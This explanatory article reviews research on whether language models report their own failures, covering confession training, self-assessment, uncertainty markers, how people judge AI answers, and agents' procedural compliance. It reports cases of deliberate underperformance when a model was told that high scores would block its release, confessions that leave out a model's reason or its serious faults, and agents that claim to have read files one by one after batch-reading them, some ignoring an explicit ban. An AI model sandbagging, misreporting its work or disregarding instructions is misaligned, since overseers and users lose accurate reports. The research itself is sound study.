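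Barak and colleagues compared a model's reports from before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, but when it had, the trained model was much more likely to say that it had broken an instruction, while the untrained one more often said it was unsure. The opposite happened in one test, where the model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored too well. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers on purpose but not to its reason.

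The reports might have improved only because the model learned what its grader liked. The researchers' main reply is that a different judge scored the tests and was asked about the specific misbehaviour in each one. They concede that the training grader seemed to prefer longer reports, and a longer report has more chances to mention the right fault. They think much of the gain plausibly came from thoroughness, but they don't rule out a gain in honesty.

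The distinction matters less for word counts. A user who wants to know whether a sentence has twelve words benefits from a more thorough report, because a thorough report includes a count.

Another objection is that a model good at predicting what the grader will notice could confess to a few small faults and leave out a serious one that the grader can't verify. The researchers reply that these predictions are rarely perfect, which makes admission the safer choice, and that they can give the grader more computing power and punish omissions heavily. Critics expect these measures to work for blatant cheating by current models but doubt they will work for much more capable ones. The objection is weak for simple instructions, because a program can check the report.

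Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed form may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers used them to train away the behaviour that models confess to. Such training would favour models that behave well, but also models that behave badly and hide it.

### Predicting which questions a model can answer

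A confession comes after the answer, so it cannot prevent a failure. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger model.

Each model first tried every question five times to establish which ones it could answer. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of the five answers was right. Science questions were multiple choice, where guessing is easier, so at least three answers had to be right. The mathematics rule is generous, since a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will get at least one of five right $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$ of the time. A decision to attempt such a problem then counts as correct, although a single attempt will usually fail.

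The researchers then compared two ways of training on these labels. In *supervised training*, the model learns to reproduce a given text, in this case either the label alone or a written explanation followed by the label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision, and gets +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

They scored the decisions with macro-F1. For each of the two options, solving and passing on, F1 combines two things: how often the model is right when it chooses that option, and how many of the questions that belong there it finds. If $T$ is the number of correct choices of an option, $W$ the number of wrong choices of it, and $M$ the number of questions that belonged there but that the model missed, then

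$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + W + M} .$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for solving questions and for passing on them. A model that can solve 80 of 100 questions and attempts all 100 scores 160/180, or 0.89, for solving and 0 for passing, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

The table gives the results on mathematics. "Ability kept" compares a model's performance on the problems after training with its performance before.

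| Model | Macro-F1 before | Labels only | Ability kept | Reinforcement learning | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84.3% | 0.75 | 100.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.1% | 0.89 | 101.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3.0% | 0.89 | 100.8% |

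Training on labels alone nearly destroyed the ability of four of the six models to solve the problems. The same weights produce both the assessment and the solution, so changing them to improve one can damage the other. A problem the original model could solve is then still labeled "solve" after the trained model has lost the ability, so a model that has learned the label perfectly now gives the wrong assessment. Yang and colleagues therefore had each trained model attempt the questions again, five times each, and scored its decisions against the new results.

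Supervised training with explanations reduced ability much less, preserving about 83% to 91% of it on average. Reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of it and gave the best decisions on mathematics for every model. Its results on science were weaker, with macro-F1 between 0.57 and 0.69, and both kinds of training with explanations did slightly better for Qwen3-14B.

A developer can avoid the damage by training a separate component. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small add-on to the model to report honestly. The add-on is inactive while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change that answer. However, Yang and colleagues got worse results when they used separate components to predict success. A probe scored about 0.70 on mathematics for the two smallest Qwen models, compared with about 0.85 for reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

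The trained models might only have learned which problems are hard in general. A test of this compared two Qwen models' decisions on 722 programming problems with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, the decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the Qwen model's own success. After controlling for the Qwen model's own success, the correlation with OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but a single comparison model is a weak measure of general difficulty. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the average result of several models was a much better guide.

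The skill can also carry over to a new kind of task. The two Qwen models had trained only on mathematics or science, yet the macro-F1 of their decisions about programming problems rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to as much as 0.63 for Qwen3-4B.

### Marking uncertainty during and after reasoning

A model's choice between attempting a question and passing it on doesn't show how confident the model is. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to express uncertainty on factual questions, either with a probability after the reasoning or with a marker during it.

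For the first, the model states a probability $p$ that its answer is right. It gets a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2 .$$

This is highest when $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. The $q^2$ term also raises the reward when the model is right more often, which discourages it from giving poor answers and honestly reporting low confidence.

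After training, the model's accuracy hardly changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%, but its overconfidence fell from 52 percentage points to 4.5. The share of its wrong answers that it gave more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

In the second method, the model writes the word "uncertain" in angle brackets whenever a step in its reasoning seems unreliable. Software can then look up the missing fact before the model answers. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is $q$, using the marker gives a higher expected score when $3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q)$, or when $q$ is below about 57%.

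After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions, so about four in ten wrong answers still had none. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from the model following a formatting instruction more often. The prompt told the model to put its answer on the last line, where the grader looked for it. Only 59% of responses had such a line before training, compared with 99.9% afterwards.

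### Few results on formatting

Among these training experiments, only OpenAI's word-count experiment rewarded a model for reporting whether it had followed a formatting instruction. Feng and colleagues used puzzles, Yang and colleagues used mathematics, science and programming, and Guo and colleagues used factual questions. OpenAI's 4.4% figure covers tests of several behaviors, including hallucination and cheating on impossible tasks, so it isn't an error rate for reports on word counts or commas.

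Related work trains models to follow formatting instructions. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), a system that improves models automatically, used about 18,000 verified answers with explanations based on checks a program can compute. It later added 8,000 self-checking examples for exact counts and word-choice rules. This training could also improve models' reports of their failures, because a model that counts its words before answering is less likely to miss an error.

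Capability self-assessment would be easy to try on writing instructions. IFEval's checkers can label five attempts at a prompt without human grading, and a second set of attempts after training would show whether the model's ability to comply had changed. The labels would need a stricter rule than the one for mathematics, because someone who asks for twelve words usually gets one answer rather than the best of five. Guo and colleagues' reward for stated probabilities would avoid this problem because it needs only the checker's result for a single answer.

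## What users can see and what they should check

When a model doesn't report its failures, a user can judge only by the finished text. Most research on how people judge such text uses exam or trivia questions, not formatting rules, and participants usually can't work out the right answer themselves. The results therefore show how people respond to wording and length when they have to take an answer on trust. A user who has set a word limit can count the words instead.

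### Judging an answer by how it reads

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). In the first part, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

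The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which participants couldn't see. In the table, "matched wording" refers to a later part of the study, in which the explanation's wording reflected that probability.

| Measure | Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
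| AUROC | People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error (points) | Model's own probability | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error (points) | People, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error (points) | People, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |

People who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, their calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities were much more informative, but the explanations didn't reflect them.

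Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second part of the study, 179 people read explanations of three lengths, from about 9 words to as many as 115. The AUROC was 0.54 for the longest and 0.57 for the shortest. Length could also mislead users about simple instructions, because Heo and colleagues found that answers that broke their instructions tended to be longer.

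Small differences in length may not affect users' confidence. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant that related its answers to the user's situation wrote 21 more words per answer and used easier language. Neither length nor readability predicted how much users' confidence changed.

Confident wording also affects users. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that readers take a statement without hedges as a confident one. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Combining this figure with each model's rate of confident errors put the estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers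 are right or wrong.

Users can't always rely on their own doubts to catch a wrong answer. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were slightly more confident, asked fewer follow-up questions and spent eight seconds less on each question. The wrong answers may have matched what participants already believed, which would make them especially hard to catch.

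### Whether a warning helps

For the matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin each explanation with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual probability. They then kept only the participants' ratings where the phrase agreed with the probability, so they simulated a model whose wording matches its probability rather than testing one. They also chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" that gave the best result on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged over all cut-offs was 0.65 rather than 0.69, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

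Better judgement didn't lead to better answers on the exam questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to correct it. Warnings may well be more useful for simple instructions, because someone who learns that a sentence may be over its word limit can count the words and fix it.

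The form of the warning also affects how users respond. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and some saw uncertain words highlighted. Highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them less likely to check other sources. None of the three reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

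A confidence score can also be wrong. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and they were more overconfident on harder questions.

Explanations may also help users judge answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different supporting material. The middle two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

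| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only such arguments truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements, and with 25 people in each group, the gap of about 7 points between the best and worst groups could easily be due to chance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who received supporting material written by a language model trusted the AI system more and accepted more of its answers.

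Users may dislike warnings that help them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested 210 people on a placement task with an AI partner. People's decisions were among the best when the messages were hedged, but they rated those exchanges the least smooth. They rated exchanges with generic messages the smoothest and accepted nearly everything in them. A developer who trains or selects a model by user satisfaction could therefore end up removing helpful warnings.

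Many failures seem to go unnoticed in real conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used language models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 for failures and for the user's skill. Their main analysis covers about 21,000 of these. Among the least skilled users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the answer missed the request, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. Skilled users had failures in more of their conversations (64% against 24%), partly because they attempted harder tasks.

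The definitions partly explain the difference in visibility, because the labelling model counted pushing back and refining answers as signs of skill, and both also make a failure visible. A user can also notice a mistake and leave without mentioning it. The figures still suggest that a user's silence is poor evidence that an answer followed the instructions.

### Instructions about how to do the work

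Some instructions specify how to do a task. For example, an auditor might tell an AI agent to open each of 50 files separately, because a quick pass over all of them could miss something. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether agents follow such instructions after agreeing to them. The agents had a folder of 50 files, a tool that reads one file, and a tool that handles many in a single call. The software running these tools logged every call, so Shin could compare what an agent wrote with what it did.

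The compliance gap is the share of sessions in which the agent claims to follow the procedure minus the share in which it does. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 100 points under the default prompt, because it agreed in all ten sessions but used the batch tool every time. The table shows the average share of files that each model opened separately under four prompts, with ten sessions for each model and prompt.

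| Model | Default ("check these files") | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

Shin's main result is the 0% in the first column, but how to interpret it depends on the exact prompt. If the prompt only said "check these files", an agent that read them all at once broke no instruction. The second column is also odd, because the models opened more files separately on average when given a deadline, which should encourage shortcuts, than when explicitly told not to read files in batches. The prompts may have differed in more than the quoted phrases.

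The last column is better evidence of how models respond to a clear instruction. Four of the six models mostly obeyed the ban, but GPT-4o ignored it completely and Llama ignored it almost completely. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

Compliance also depended on the task. Agents complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, even though that task had no batch tool. In the file task, removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default prompt.

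Shin argues that training rewards the text an agent writes, not the steps it takes. Written reasons can earn a reward because they appear in the text, while opening files one by one does not appear there. This fits the results, but Shin also presents a proof that such training makes the gap inevitable. The proof assumes that training favours both promises to follow the procedure and shortcuts around it, which is most of its conclusion. The models that obeyed the explicit ban also show that the gap can be small.

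### Why the finished text can't settle it

Suppose one agent opens fifty files separately and another processes them in a single call. Both write, "I read each file individually and found three errors." Anyone who sees only this sentence has to judge both agents the same way, and will be wrong about one of them. Reading more carefully or using a stronger model as judge doesn't help, because the two texts are identical.

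More generally, let $q$ be the share of sessions ending in a given text in which the agent followed the procedure. The best possible judge of that text is right with probability

$$\max(q,\; 1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.5, the judge can only guess. If $q$ is 0.95, trusting the text is right 95% of the time.

Shin makes the argument with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $y$ is the text, $b$ the agent's behaviour and $f(y)$ any judgement made from the text, then

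$$I(b; f(y)) \le I(b; y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A judgement can't contain more information about the behaviour than the text does. This doesn't mean that the text contains none. Shin reaches the stronger conclusion, that the gap is undetectable from text, by assuming that the part of the behaviour the text doesn't predict is independent of the text. In practice a text can hold clues, such as a summary that mentions only six of the fifty files. Those clues can justify suspicion, but a good summary doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure.

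Shin also asked nine non-experts to read the text from 29 sessions and judge whether each agent had followed its instructions fully, partly or only in words. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, and they agreed with one another little more than chance would produce. This shows that they failed to recognise honest work, not that they were fooled by false claims. Six language models judged the same texts correctly about 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. So the text held some information about compliance, but much less than the log.

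### Three ways to verify an instruction

The right check depends on where a failure would leave evidence.

| Check | Suitable instructions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program on the text | Word counts, required or forbidden words, valid JSON | The program's definition may differ from the user's, as with hyphenated words |
| Read the text | Tone, order of points, coverage of a topic | Readers can disagree, and they can overlook omissions in fluent text |
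| Inspect a record of the work | Opening files separately, masking names before analysis, running tests before reporting | The record has to come from the software that runs the tools, not from the model |

One request can need three kinds of check. Suppose a user asks an agent to open each report separately and summarise it accurately in twenty words. A program can count the words, a person has to compare the summaries with the reports, and only a log can show whether the agent opened each report separately.

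Many chat users cannot see a log, but they can sometimes ask for the work in a form that leaves evidence in the text. When Shin told agents to report their findings on each file before opening the next, average compliance rose from 0% to 63%, though Llama stayed at 0%. Users can also send the files one at a time, which prevents the model from opening them all together. Planting a known error in one file tests whether the agent examined that file at all, but not whether it opened the file separately.

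### What each remedy guarantees

For a constraint that a program can check, the simplest remedy is to run the checker and ask for a new answer after each failure. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is

$$(1-p)^k .$$

GPT-5.5 scores 75.9% on IFBench, so three attempts would reduce failures from 24% to 1.4% if each attempt failed independently, but would not reduce them at all if the model always failed on the same prompts. The actual reduction is probably somewhere in between, since Arana and colleagues ran prompts five times and found both errors that varied between runs and errors that repeated. Including the checker's result in a retry, such as "thirteen words, one too many", gives the model new information. The software also has to show the user when every attempt has failed, or the last faulty draft will look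 like a success.

*Rejection sampling* generates several answers to a prompt and keeps one that passes a check. Dong and colleagues compared it with a method based on predicting failure and another based on further training. They measured reliable@10, the share of cases in which a model passes all ten related prompts. Rejection sampling improved it most, lifting Qwen3-4B, a small model, above Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model in their main test. The comparison isn't quite even, because the small model had several attempts at each prompt, and each extra attempt uses more computing power. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer, because a checker that tests only the form can accept a useless one.

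A model that can run code can use it to count. Small models got much better at reaching a target length when Xiao and colleagues gave them running totals. Code is less dependable if the model has to copy the text into the program, because GPT-4.1 sometimes altered the text when it did this in Su and colleagues' experiment. It is safer for the surrounding software to pass the exact answer to the checker. Only a log can confirm a model's claim that it ran a check.

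*Restricted output*, also known as constrained decoding, prevents errors of form while the model writes. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result and sets the probability of all others to zero. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token $t$ is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} .$$

After a complete item in a JSON list, for example, only a comma, a closing bracket or a space may follow. The result is valid JSON as long as the model finishes before it reaches its output limit. This would prevent the failure Zhan and colleagues often saw, in which models wrapped a valid JSON object in extra marks.

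The guarantee covers only the form, so a valid JSON object can still give the wrong date. Software could also force the Moon sentence to stop after twelve words, but the result might be "The Moon pulls the tides and lights our darkest nights with borrowed". This passes all three checks because it has twelve words, includes "tides" and has no commas, but it isn't a complete sentence.

The usual way to check tone, order and coverage automatically is to have a second model judge them. Such judges make mistakes, and the one that Goldstein and colleagues used agreed only imperfectly with people (an F1 score of 0.73). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models' confidence in exam answers was better calibrated when the answers appeared to come from the user rather than from the model itself. Presenting the text as someone else's in a new conversation may therefore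 work better than asking "Did you follow my instructions?" in the same chat.

### Relying on the model's own flags

Suppose a company generates 1,000 product descriptions and asks the model to flag any that may break the instructions. The model flags 80 of the 100 descriptions that fail, along with 45 good ones.

| | Fails | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |

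Of the 125 flagged descriptions, 80 (64%) are failures, compared with 20 of the 875 unflagged ones (2.3%). If the staff check only the flagged descriptions, they review an eighth of all the descriptions and find four-fifths of the failures.

Whether this is good enough depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with the work of a check. Checking the 125 flagged descriptions finds 80 failures, or one for about every 1.6 checks. Checking the other 875 finds only 20 more, or one for about every 44 checks. If a check takes one minute, the company should check only the flagged descriptions when a missed failure is as bad as losing between about 2 and 44 minutes of work. A slightly long product description is probably in this range. A missing safety warning is worse, so the company should check all 1,000 descriptions for it. For a word limit, a program can easily check all 1,000, so the flags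 aren't needed.

Even with a failure rate of 2.3% among unflagged descriptions, the chance that 100 of them all comply is about $0.977^{100}$, or 10%. The flags would therefore be inadequate for a catalogue that a program rejects if even one entry is invalid.

The percentages depend on how often the model fails, even if it still flags 80% of failures and 5% of good answers. The rows below use failure rates of 4.1% (GPT-5 on IFEval), 10% (the example) and 24.1% (GPT-5.5 on IFBench).

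| Failures per 1,000 | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that fail | Unflagged answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 81 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 125 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 241 | 231 | 84% | 6.3% |

When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, and staff may start to ignore them. An unflagged description is less trustworthy when failures are common.

The example also makes an optimistic assumption about the accuracy of the model's flags, which have an AUROC of 0.875. The best of the five models that Su and colleagues tested as judges reached 0.79 with a simple yes-or-no verdict. With OpenAI's confession training, a larger share of hallucinations was caught than in the example, but there were more false alarms. The small models that Heo and colleagues tested performed close to chance on subtle errors. If the model flagged 125 descriptions at random, about 10% of the unflagged ones would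 fail, the same rate as before flagging.

Before relying on the flags, a company can check a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many contain failures. If a sample of 150 contains none, the failure rate among unflagged answers is probably below 2%. The company should sample each type of instruction separately, because a model that reliably flags missing keywords may still fail to flag most wrong word counts.
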